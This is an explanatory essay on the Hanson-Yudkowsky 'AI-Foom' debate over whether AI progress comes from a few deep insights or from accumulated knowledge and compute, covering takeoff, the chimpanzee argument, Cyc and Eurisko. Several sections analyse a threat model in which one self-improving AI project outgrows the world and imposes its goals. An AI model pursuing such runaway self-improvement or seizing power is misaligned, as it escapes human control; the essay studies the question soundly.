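# Few deep insights versus accumulated knowledge and computing power as the driver of AI progress

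## The 2008 dispute and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what makes AI systems more capable. One view is that progress depends on a few deep insights into how thinking works, and that once someone has them, a machine can learn most of the rest by itself. The other is that progress comes from computing power, large stores of knowledge and many small improvements. A well-known version is the debate between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, which began in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free book of more than 700 pages, collects most of the debate. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself from insignificance to dominance in a very short time.

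In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. In his July 2011 post *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson predicted that machines far more intelligent than people would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture adding only a little.

### The two men and their exchanges

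Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and has degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science. According to his university staff page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, but in the debate he drew mostly on the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and worked there on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose values stay good for people even as it rewrites itself. He started from the idea of an optimization process, which is anything, such as natural selection or a human mind, that can hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities.

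They never resolved their difference in method. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own concepts and that no wider community had tested them on past cases. Yudkowsky answered that the economists' data all came from a world in which human brains did the inventing, so those data could not show what happens when the inventor itself gets faster or better.

In a short first round in June 2008, Yudkowsky argued that past growth curves are a poor guide to a machine able to redesign its own mind, and Hanson replied that long-tested social science was still a safer basis than a new theory. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that would secretly improve its own tools, use those to make still better ones, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even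 a tiny chance of working and, if nothing would, why anyone should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

On 18 November, Hanson set out what he took to be common ground. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. One feasible route was direct programming, "based on a few big and lots of little insights". Another was to copy a real human brain into a computer, which Hanson thought would succeed sooner. He therefore allowed for some big insights from the outset, and the dispute was about the proportion of big insights to little ones. He wrote that the largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

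The posts continued into December 2008, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky and Hanson next argued in person on 29 June 2011, for about ninety minutes, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion (the runaway self-improvement of AI) would soon control a larger share of the world than the first farmers or the first industrial nations had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, in a count the moderator called highly unscientific. Both sides lost votes, so the clearest effect was to make people less sure. Hanson thought his "win" probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

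Four days later he published his written summary, which explains that he thought everything depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. The book followed in 2013, and Econlib (2013), an economics site, posted about the free edition that September. The book contains the posts, the transcript, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how fast a self-improving AI might grow. LessWrong, the discussion site to which Yudkowsky had moved his writing, also lists a 2014 post by Hanson.

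### Why the source of intelligence mattered to them

Hanson and Yudkowsky cared about where intelligence comes from because they thought the answer would decide who ends up with power. If a few insights suffice, a small team could find the last of them and build a machine that learns better than everyone else's. The machine could use that advantage to find further improvements before anyone caught up, and the rest of the world would have to live with whatever goals it had. If ability instead consists of thousands of separate pieces, no team ever holds more than a fraction of them. At Jane Street, Hanson described a race in which one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals have thirty that it lacks, both sets leak, and the overall lead stays small. He granted that when only one thing matters, it is more likely that one team has it and the others do not. Yudkowsky accepted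 this link and said in his closing remarks that Hanson's picture depended on the causes of intelligence being divided very finely among many places, but he did not think they were.

"Takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, has two properties that are easy to confuse: its speed and whether it is local, meaning confined to one project. In 2008 Yudkowsky spoke of a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, though he added later that year that one lasting two years would suit his argument equally well. Hanson objected to the claim that takeoff would be local, but he was ready to believe in very fast growth if the whole world economy took part in it.

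### Architecture, content, compute and insight

Architecture is the general design by which a system learns and thinks, and content is the specific knowledge and skill it holds. Hanson compared architecture to a city's plan of roads, subways and pipes, and content to all the people in the city and the particular things they do there. He bet that if someone laid out a better-planned New York in the desert, few people would move to it, because most of the old city's value is in its content. Yudkowsky preferred to compare intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function.

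The line between architecture and content is not sharp. Hanson said at Jane Street that a mind could certainly hold far more than a human mind does, but that he would call most of the addition content where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. He also said that an architecture of a million little pieces is really content. Yudkowsky counted some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes.

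Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system, whether or not those operations are useful. Hanson treated compute separately from architecture. He noted that faster chips help a machine outdo a brain but give no team an advantage over its competitors, because every team can have them.

Insight is the hardest of the four terms to define. In November 2008 Yudkowsky defined it as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, and gave Newton's calculus as his example. He also told a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They become able to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until they can do nearly every sum they meet and general addition would no longer help them. A child who learns to carry the one has the general method that the creatures lack. Hanson did not object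 to the definition, but replied that insights differ enormously in scope, and that there are probably a great many narrow ones and only a few wide ones. A *deep* insight here is one of the wide ones, a rare idea about thinking in general that brings a large gain across many tasks. People disagree about what counts as rare, large or general.

### How a neural network learns

In 2008, Yudkowsky's example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram for reasoning about causes with probabilities. Hanson pointed to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which come from a different tradition, so the terms of the debate need some reinterpretation before they apply.

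A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula. It takes in numbers that stand for words or pixels, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters, and combines the results, layer after layer, to produce new numbers. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of parameters or many more. They start out random, so the output is noise at first.

Training is the process of finding better values. For a language model the data are text, which the training program cuts into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program compares this forecast with the token that actually comes next. The prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A forecast of 50% for the right token costs 0.69, a forecast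 of 1% costs 4.6, and complete certainty in the right token costs nothing. Calculus then shows, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the loss)

Then it takes the next batch of text and does the same, for trillions of tokens in a large run. Grammar rules and the names of capital cities end up in the parameters because they help to predict text, not because anyone enters them.

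Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the corrections to the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²², FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would take nearly two years to do this, and a thousand such chips would take about seventeen hours if they shared the work perfectly. Getting more compute is therefore largely a matter of spending more money, and a developer can use the same budget for a bigger model or more training text.

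This first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Developers then commonly train the model on example answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which there is no text to copy. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a person, a second network that imitates people's judgments, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs or which side won a game.

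In a neural network, the architecture is the shape of the formula together with the procedure that adjusts it. The best-known example is the transformer of 2017, a design that relates all the positions in a text to one another. The content is in the parameters after training. In 2008 "content" could still suggest facts that somebody had typed in, as with Cyc, whereas training produces content from data and compute. This makes it hard to judge which side was right, because a neural network resembles Yudkowsky's kind of machine in using a general learning procedure that starts from random numbers, but resembles Hanson's in needing large amounts of human writing and computation.

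### Four questions inside one dispute

The debate reads at first like a single question with two answers. It contains at least four, and the sections that follow take them one at a time:

- How many deep insights does general intelligence require, and how much does each contribute?
- How much compute does it require, and how far can a better method stand in for compute?
- How much human knowledge must a system absorb, and how much can it find out for itself?
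- How easily does an advance at one laboratory spread to the others?

Hanson had already distinguished several of these in a post of 16 November 2008 that listed what lets the best competitor in any field pull far ahead of the rest. The list included large differences in resources, "lumpy" design (quality that depends on a few crucial choices) and the rate at which information leaks. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

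The answers can combine in ways that match neither man's position. A single deep insight gives nobody a lead if its discoverers publish it. Heavy reliance on compute, which Hanson put on his side of the dispute, could still concentrate power if only a few firms can pay for it, as the item about resources on his own list implies. A few insights can also be combined with a great deal of human knowledge. In the scenario Yudkowsky sketched at Jane Street, the team builds its machine on a handful of key ideas, and the machine then takes in what people have already written on the internet.

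In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson said that firms in every industry try to keep secrets from leaking and fail. Yudkowsky thought that more money would buy more secrecy. When Hanson asked why firms did not buy it, Yudkowsky named the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, as an organisation that does. Neither gave a figure for how long a secret lasts.

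## The argument that a few deep insights would be enough

On 11 December 2008, near the end of the main debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. Those about insight are on page 406 of his debate book with Hanson. He traced intelligence to architecture and architecture to deep insights, and wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn many things rather than knowing many things. He admitted that he had hardly argued on the blog for the step from architecture to deep insights.

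He wrote on pages 402 and 403 that even a well-designed mind would need data and computation, but much less of both than a human being uses, so a few programmers acting as teachers, and later the internet, would be enough.

He expected the method of learning to be compact because of what had happened in other sciences. In a post of 7 December 2008 he recalled that stars, chemistry and life had once seemed impenetrable. Alchemists memorised long lists of things one could do with acid, and the work became much easier once scientists understood what was going on. He thought most AI researchers were still at the alchemists' stage, and he criticised every plan for building AI without first understanding intelligence. One such plan, on page 346, was to raise the money for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He compared such plans to hitting the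 problem with a very big rock.

Hanson commented under the post that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone hoping for insights has to ask how often they come and how many are needed. Yudkowsky answered (p. 351) that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time. Most of the evidence he then gave is about whether they exist.

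### How many insights

At the Jane Street debate in 2011, he estimated that there were "probably about ten more insights" to find, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred (p. 445). He meant insights as big as the treatment of causality in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, the 1988 book in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out Bayes nets. He looked at what *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* seemed to show that scientists did and did not understand, and judged how many ideas of that size would fill the gaps. He called this one of his more intuitive arguments. A better estimate is hard to make, because nobody can measure an idea that nobody has had, and one of those gaps might take one idea or fifty to fill.

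Yudkowsky also argued that the brain's design was unlikely to contain a thousand deep mathematical insights, because the genome has too little room for them. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays level, two of the sixteen on average go on to reproduce. Selection has then picked one in eight, which is worth three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. He cited an estimate that natural selection can add only about one bit per generation to a species' genes, though he mentioned another argument for a faster rate. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk. That left some thirty thousand genes to specify the whole body, so he reasoned that the design of the brain must be short.

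The calculation limits the length of the design but is weaker evidence of how many ideas the design contains. Ten per cent of 750 megabytes is enough for the text of a hundred long novels, and thirty thousand genes could encode many small tricks.

A few minutes later, on page 450, Yudkowsky gave a much lower figure. Hanson had said that a machine in a basement would need a whole series of powerful ideas to outdo the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky replied that it seemed to need just "one or two". On page 486, he imagined a team with five insights of its own that took another ten or so from published work. The figures are consistent if ten or fifteen is the total number of insights that a thinking machine requires, and one or two is the number that separates the winner from its rivals.

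### Hanson's list of reasons

In his post after the debate, Hanson reduced Yudkowsky's case to six reasons for thinking that very powerful insights remain undiscovered, and answered each in a few sentences. He chose the reasons himself and left out the argument from the size of the genome.

One reason was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this correlation with a statistical common factor, which IQ scores approximate. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that general intelligence is a real thing that a designer could improve as a whole. He added, on pages 480 and 481, that thirty IQ points make a large practical difference, but a tiny one compared with what new brain areas might make. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes. People who are clever in one way may marry people who are clever in another, different abilities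 may support each other, or brains may vary in some general chemical resource.

These are only rival explanations, so Yudkowsky's could still be true. Hanson's other objection was stronger. He saw little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that other people lack, and Yudkowsky had himself said that all healthy people have the same mental machinery. If they do, we cannot learn from the differences between them what a new architecture would add. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky called the common factor "pretty weak evidence".

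Another reason was that people make systematic mistakes. Yudkowsky's example was the Wason selection task, a puzzle about cards with a number on one side and a letter on the other. To check the rule that a card with an even number has a vowel on its back, one has to turn over the even numbers and the consonants, but most people leave the consonants alone. He thought that correcting such flaws would raise a mind well above the human level. On page 400 he estimated that scientists would make their key discoveries at least a thousand times faster if they wasted no thought on red herrings and silly ideas.

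Hanson answered that any brain has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that cheaper computing will make minds more reliable without any new idea. He had made a better reply in 2008, when he said he could tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The mistakes are good evidence that better minds are possible, which Hanson never denied, but they do not show that a few ideas would produce them.

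Yudkowsky also pointed to the invention of science. The experimental method worked in both chemistry and biology, and people who had it developed specialised skills much faster than earlier civilisations had. He said on page 482 that Hanson's view requires there to be no "master trick" for producing content, and science looked to him like one. Hanson replied that science needed enough people communicating with one another, that people had probably tried similar things before on too small a scale, and that it required no change in the brain. He gave no example of an earlier attempt. His reply offers a different explanation of when science arose, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's point, since a general method for producing knowledge does exist. However, the method spread beyond the people who first had it, so it is a poor model for an insight that gives one group a lasting lead.

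Hanson's list also included the habits of researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. They concentrated on architectures and used little of each other's content. Hanson pointed out that they were a small minority, that most AI researchers collected small insights, and that academic careers discourage big team projects because small changes to a large system are hard to publish. This answer is sufficient, because what researchers like to work on is weak evidence of what will succeed. Yudkowsky had raised the matter at Jane Street to make another point, that AI projects did not trade with one another the way countries do.

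### The chimpanzee argument

The other two reasons on the list concern chimpanzees, and they are the heart of his case. He never set the argument out formally, but on pages 447 to 450 it runs roughly as follows:

1. Chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, though some of the human ones are larger.
2. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which is too recent for natural selection to have built complex new machinery in the brain.
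3. Humans have left chimpanzees and every other animal far behind, and there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better.
4. A small change in architecture can therefore produce an enormous gain in ability.
5. So a few ideas about architecture, of a kind that people could discover, would do the same for a machine.

Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain why this is easy to overlook. Suppose that a mental mechanism needs ten genes and that half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 then has all ten, so selection cannot favour the complete mechanism until most of its parts are common. Complex machinery therefore spreads one piece at a time until the whole species has it. As a result, everyone we have worked with or competed against has essentially the same architecture as us. People differ largely in what they have learned, which can make it seem that only content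 matters.

Hanson accepted that something happened to humans but thought it was culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, free hands and wider travel gave them more use for it, and culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it to build on. Chimpanzees could not copy humans or work alongside them, so the first species to cross the threshold took all the gains. This account explains the gap without a major change in brain architecture, but the brain still matters. Yudkowsky gave the example of Kanzi, a bonobo he mistakenly called a chimpanzee, who picked up some symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi grew up among people and their culture and still did not become a scientist, so a human child's ability to absorb a culture must depend at least partly on the child's brain.

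Hanson gave two answers to the question of why chimpanzees cannot work as scientists, and the second is stronger. He first said that humans have domesticated very few species, and that most animals refuse orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. That may explain why chimpanzees do not do simple jobs. But when Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson avoided the question, saying only that many laboratory jobs do not require much intelligence. His second answer was that people with low IQs cannot work at the top levels of society either, and nobody concludes that they lack a special architecture. This answers the argument directly, because it shows that being unable to do science is not by itself a sign of a missing mechanism.

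### From a small change to a few ideas

The fourth step is fairly secure, since Hanson concedes that a modest biological change had vast consequences once it crossed a threshold. The fifth step is the weak one, partly because of things Yudkowsky himself had written.

In November 2008 he described the difference between humans and chimpanzees as "a whole bag of design improvements" (pp. 135–136). He guessed that a better ability to model other minds led to better self-modelling, which led to language, politics and selection for wit, with each change making the next more valuable. He said explicitly that no single improvement put humans ahead. This chain of many modest steps resembles Hanson's picture of progress at least as much as it resembles one or two deep insights, although all the steps took place within a single lineage.

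The short time does not show how many improvements evolution made, either. If a generation lasts twenty years, five million years contain 250,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 250,000 bits, or about 30 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of text. Ten pages can hold one brilliant idea or several hundred small adjustments.

The change may also have been largely in size. According to the first step of the argument, some human brain areas are larger versions of the chimpanzee's, and on page 479 Yudkowsky put the whole human brain at about four times the size. He argued there that a bigger brain gains far more than several small brains that have to communicate with each other. If so, the difference between humans and chimpanzees could be something like extra compute in an existing design. He disagreed with this reading in his 2013 report, writing on page 613 that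 the differences were almost certainly in the algorithms, the procedures that the brain follows. Comparing the two species cannot settle the question, because their brains differ in both size and algorithms.

Even a single genetic change need not correspond to an idea that anyone could state, because natural selection keeps whatever works without any understanding of why. Yudkowsky himself distinguishes between insights that exist and insights that people can find, and the chimpanzee argument gives no reason to think that researchers would find in decades what took natural selection millions of years to produce. He would reply that people search far more efficiently than evolution does, because they can see why an idea is good and apply the reason elsewhere. That is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the record of human invention, not from the comparison with chimpanzees.

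Hanson's best objection, on page 450, was that we cannot infer from one past jump how many more remain. Yudkowsky agreed that returns on better mind design must diminish eventually, but saw nothing special about the human level that would make it the stopping point.

### How a small project could overtake the world

Yudkowsky's expectation that one project could outgrow everyone else depended on the insights being few and on each one helping the machine find the next. He explained the second condition with a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission in a reactor causes. For an AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

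His worked example, on page 154, was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it runs on its own code and becomes 20% faster. It can then get through 20% more optimizing in the same time, which brings the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, and never more than 25%:

total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), when k is less than 1

With k = 0.2 the total is 1.25. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942 had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. With a k of 0.9994 the reaction would have died out, although the pile of uranium and graphite would have been almost the same size.

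A single project could plausibly push its k above 1 if AI progress depends on a few large insights. With thousands of small ones, a project's own discoveries would speed up its progress too little for that. Yudkowsky thought that a machine past the threshold would also be very fast, since computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. At a speed-up of one million, a machine would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. He told the Jane Street audience that the time since Socrates would pass in eight hours, though at that speed-up it would take about 21.

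Hanson doubted that the feedback would be strong enough. In real economies many things speed each other up, but other factors hold growth back, so it is usually steady and exponential. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough (p. 355). Three days later he estimated that a takeover would need an improvement of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings.

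Yudkowsky replied on page 400 that the self-improving stage would need only two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), after which growth would continue by other means. Hanson's twenty insights would just cover the top of that range, a factor of a million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Hanson had in mind something like total economic output. Still, the disagreement was much more about numbers than their exchanges usually suggested.

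Yudkowsky expected one project to cross the threshold much as chimpanzees' relatives did when they became human (p. 460). Hanson had already replied in 2008 that genes hardly ever pass between species, so chimpanzees had no means of acquiring what humans had (p. 128). The comparison with apes therefore fails on this point too, since rival laboratories can hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. Yudkowsky's answer relied partly on his view that AIs with different designs could not easily share what they knew.

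### What Yudkowsky later revised

In discussions published in late 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be further towards his side of the debate than his own position had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more compute. He could now imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat beyond human ability without recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself. He had told Hanson that this process would make fast gains possible. He also thought it more plausible than before that AI would spend some time at levels short of superintelligence before any rapid self-improvement began.

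Yudkowsky could fairly count the simplicity of the architecture in his favour, since Hanson had expected a great deal of separate machinery for separate skills, and one fairly simple design went a long way. The role of compute supports him less. In 2008 he had guessed that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind of about human level. He had also likened the plan of using large neural networks on very large computers to hitting the problem with a rock, but that plan was close to what worked, and it worked without the understanding he had thought necessary. However, he had also valued that understanding for another reason, warning on page 345 that people who built an AI they did not understand could not predict that it would do anything good.

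The revision also weakens the case that a small project could win if only a few insights are needed. If ability rises because developers pay for more computation, a basement project cannot keep up, however good its ideas are, and a richer competitor that learns the same simple design can overtake it.

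## The argument that knowledge and resources do the work

Hanson expected a basement project to fail even if its ideas were good, because its machine would start with almost no knowledge. At Jane Street he said that people carry a vast capacity in their heads, and that machines were far behind and would somehow have to inherit it (p. 443). He thought a machine that tried to rediscover the world by itself would need an almost inconceivable advantage at learning. He compared minds with nations and cities, where large ones can grow larger because of their existing size.

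Yudkowsky believed that a few insights could supply exactly that advantage, so Hanson also had to explain why such insights would be rare. In his post of July 2011, Hanson gave five reasons:

1. According to research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small advances.
2. The great accelerations in human history came from better ways of spreading innovations.
3. Older AI researchers say that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
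4. Douglas Lenat, who wrote the AI program that Yudkowsky most respected, concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.
5. Most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods on a larger scale, and the recent ones also combined many small contributions.

### Small advances and the power law

Hanson illustrated the need for small advances with Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who he thought had come closer than anyone to carrying out the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having displaced anybody. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done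 much better if he had been able to see modern software. He wrote (p. 10) that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky instead thought the important factor was how directly a project's results feed into its next round of work, and a better mouse did not make Engelbart's team smarter. The failure of Engelbart's project is only one case, and it fits both explanations.

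On page 144 Hanson put his point that narrow insights are common and wide ones rare into a rough mathematical form. He wrote that insights probably follow something like a power law. In a power law, the number of items falls by a fixed factor each time their size rises by a fixed factor:

number of insights of size s = C × s^(−a)

C is a constant, and a measures how quickly insights become rarer as their size increases. The table shows two invented fields. In field A, the number of insights falls twentyfold for every tenfold rise in size (a is about 1.3), and in field B it falls fivefold (a is about 0.7).

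| Size of each insight | Number in A | Total value in A | Number in B | Total value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 125 | 125 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 25 | 250 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| All sizes | 8,421 | 15,000 | 156 | 1,875 |

In field A, the smallest insights supply 53% of the value and the one giant supplies 7%. In field B, the giant alone supplies 53%. Both fields have many small insights and few large ones, so both fit Hanson's remark on page 144, but field B is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view. The dividing line is a = 1, where every row has the same total. Hanson's 2011 claim that most value comes from small innovations therefore requires an a above 1, and he gave no value for a in either statement.

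In the same comment, Hanson made a point in Yudkowsky's favour. He wrote that insights of large scope give a permanent advantage, while small ones stay useful only as long as the narrow problem they solve still matters. A count like the one in the table doesn't account for this, so it overstates the long-run value of small insights.

Hanson argued that innovations with wider scope are rarer and need more small innovations to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an insight that improved all of it would be among the rarest. In February 2010 he added an argument specific to minds, comparing them to cities. Nobody has a deep theory of why New York works, he wrote, and its parts depend on one another so intricately that no planner could know enough to redesign the whole city (p. 233). He thought both minds and cities improve best by gradual change.

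Neural networks only partly fit Hanson's argument. Training adjusts billions of interdependent parameters at once without anyone having to understand how they fit together, so ignorance of the details is less of an obstacle than he supposed. However, each adjustment is tiny, and the network improves gradually.

### What past accelerations can show

Hanson's historical argument rested on the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He argued that whatever first distinguished humans did not immediately increase the number of them the land could support, but only made that number grow faster. He thought the same was true of farming and industry. He concluded that each change had mainly been a better way to spread innovations, and that any improvement in the brain must have worked in the same way. In February 2013 he added that the gains had been shared more equally each time, which weakens the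 case for expecting one AI project to take everything.

Yudkowsky replied that population is a poor measure of how good a design is. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy (p. 532 of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky). It would replace the old wolves, but the same prey would feed fewer wolves. This answers Hanson's inference by showing that a large gain in ability may not show up in population. It also makes Yudkowsky's own theory harder to check, and Hanson said there was little reason to believe the theory if it could not be connected to the historical record. Hanson himself called the three events a useful but weak guide.

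The saying among older researchers is even weaker evidence. Hanson wrote in 2008 that he had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" (p. 355), in systems that had too little content. He was describing research that had not yet produced general intelligence, so his observation cannot show what successful research would look like. Rearranging old parts can also be a large advance.

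### Lenat, Eurisko and Cyc

Both sides of the debate claimed the work of the American computer scientist Lenat. Yudkowsky thought Lenat's 1980s program Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It worked on problems in several fields by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some of its heuristics were about heuristics, so it could revise its own rules, including its rules for revising rules. For example, it changed a rule to investigate extreme cases into one to investigate cases close to the extremes (p. 521). After a while it stopped finding useful changes.

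Yudkowsky blamed the program's design. He thought that each improvement led to too few others, and that Eurisko had none of the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat thought the program knew too little. He concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they have little to build on, and that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. He began Cyc in 1984 to do this. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that Cyc's code was only scaffolding for its content, and that they changed the code when a new fact would not fit.

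Cyc stores a fact as a relation between named things. In a simplified version of its notation, two facts might look like this:

(isa Bob Engineer)
(genls Engineer Person)

The first line means that Bob is an engineer, and the second that every engineer is a person. A general rule states that if X is an A, and every A is a B, then X is a B. The part of Cyc that reasons, its inference engine, matches the two facts to the rule and derives a third:

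(isa Bob Person)

If another rule is that every person has a mother, the engine can then infer that Bob has a mother, although nobody entered that fact. It reaches answers through chains of such steps, and a user can check each one.

On page 227 Hanson praised Cyc as a store of knowledge "with a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He told Yudkowsky that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take the conclusion of its author, Lenat, seriously. But he wrote that Cyc held so small a fraction of common sense that it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI soon. He also made a testable prediction that if knowing a great deal was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

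Yudkowsky thought that there was almost no knowledge in Cyc to import. On page 228 he proposed a test for any supposed AI, which is to replace all the English names in it with random labels and see what it can still do. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc would still derive its conclusions, but the example above would become:

(R1 G17 G42)
(R2 G42 G88)
so (R1 G17 G88)

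Nothing in these lines concerns Bob or engineers, and Yudkowsky argued that nothing in the originals did either, because the English words had meaning only for the people who typed and read them. He also complained that Cyc could not reason with probabilities, make decisions, sense or act, and said he would not fear it even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the Moon.

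Hanson replied that the test was unfair. If every word a person spoke or heard were replaced with a random label, they could no longer hold a conversation, but nobody would conclude that they knew nothing. Yudkowsky pointed out that a trained chimpanzee could hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without understanding them, and that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees cannot, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best ability to start with.

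Language models help to show what was right in each position. A language model also receives words as arbitrary numbers, which its developers could shuffle before training without harming it. It learns to use them from the patterns in an enormous amount of text. Arbitrary symbols were therefore not what doomed Cyc, contrary to what Yudkowsky's test implied. Cyc had only the relations people had thought to enter, and no good way of learning more. Yudkowsky was right about the importance of learning, and he had said in 2008 that people overlook the power of a mind's learning procedures.

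By July 2011 Hanson had retreated a little. He wrote on page 497 that Cyc had much content but still did not learn fast, and that it might need more, or that Lenat might have sought "the wrong content or format". Needing more content could excuse any failure, since there is always more to add. Blaming the format was a real concession, because Lenat and Guha had held that how a system represents its knowledge matters less than its content.

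Cyc never became what Lenat had planned. By 2023 Cycorp, the company that developed it, claimed that Cyc contained about 25 million statements and 40,000 kinds of relation. The company still had customers and advertised that they could audit Cyc's conclusions. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts, but the developers of the leading systems did not, and their systems learned far more from text than Cyc ever held.

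### Four claims that Hanson's view combines

On page 355 Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. A typed fact, a skill learned from examples and a programmer's trick are all small and modular, so all three count as content. Add computing power, and the view that knowledge and resources do the work turns out to contain four separate claims:

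- **Hand-entered facts.** People can give a machine what it needs by writing it down in a formal language, as Lenat tried to do.
- **Knowledge learned from data.** A machine must absorb a great deal, but it can extract this from examples. Hanson cited an essay by Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, on how large amounts of data beat elegant theories.
- **Computing resources.** Old methods start to work when someone can afford to run them on a large enough scale.
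- **Many small technical improvements.** Hanson's example was Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 by integrating many different techniques.

Nearly four decades of work on Cyc are strong evidence against the hope that hand-entered facts would lead to a machine that learns for itself, but almost no evidence about learning from data, because typing is so slow. At one statement a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would enter 120,000 statements a year, so 25 million would take about 208 years. A program that learns from text needs no typist, so its knowledge can grow as fast as its developers can pay for computation.

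Cyc did not test the effect of computing power either. A faster computer would have searched longer chains of the same facts without adding new ones, which is also the point of Yudkowsky's remark about the Moon. Cyc also did not test whether thousands of refinements to a learning system add up to a large gain, because it was not mainly a learning system.

Each of the remaining claims could be wrong on its own. If systems that had never seen human writing matched those that had, that would weaken the claim about learned knowledge. The claim about computing power would be weaker if systems using little of it regularly outperformed those using far more, and the claim about small improvements would be weaker if a few changes accounted for most of the progress. Yudkowsky could accept some of these claims without giving up his main point, since he expected his machine to read the internet.

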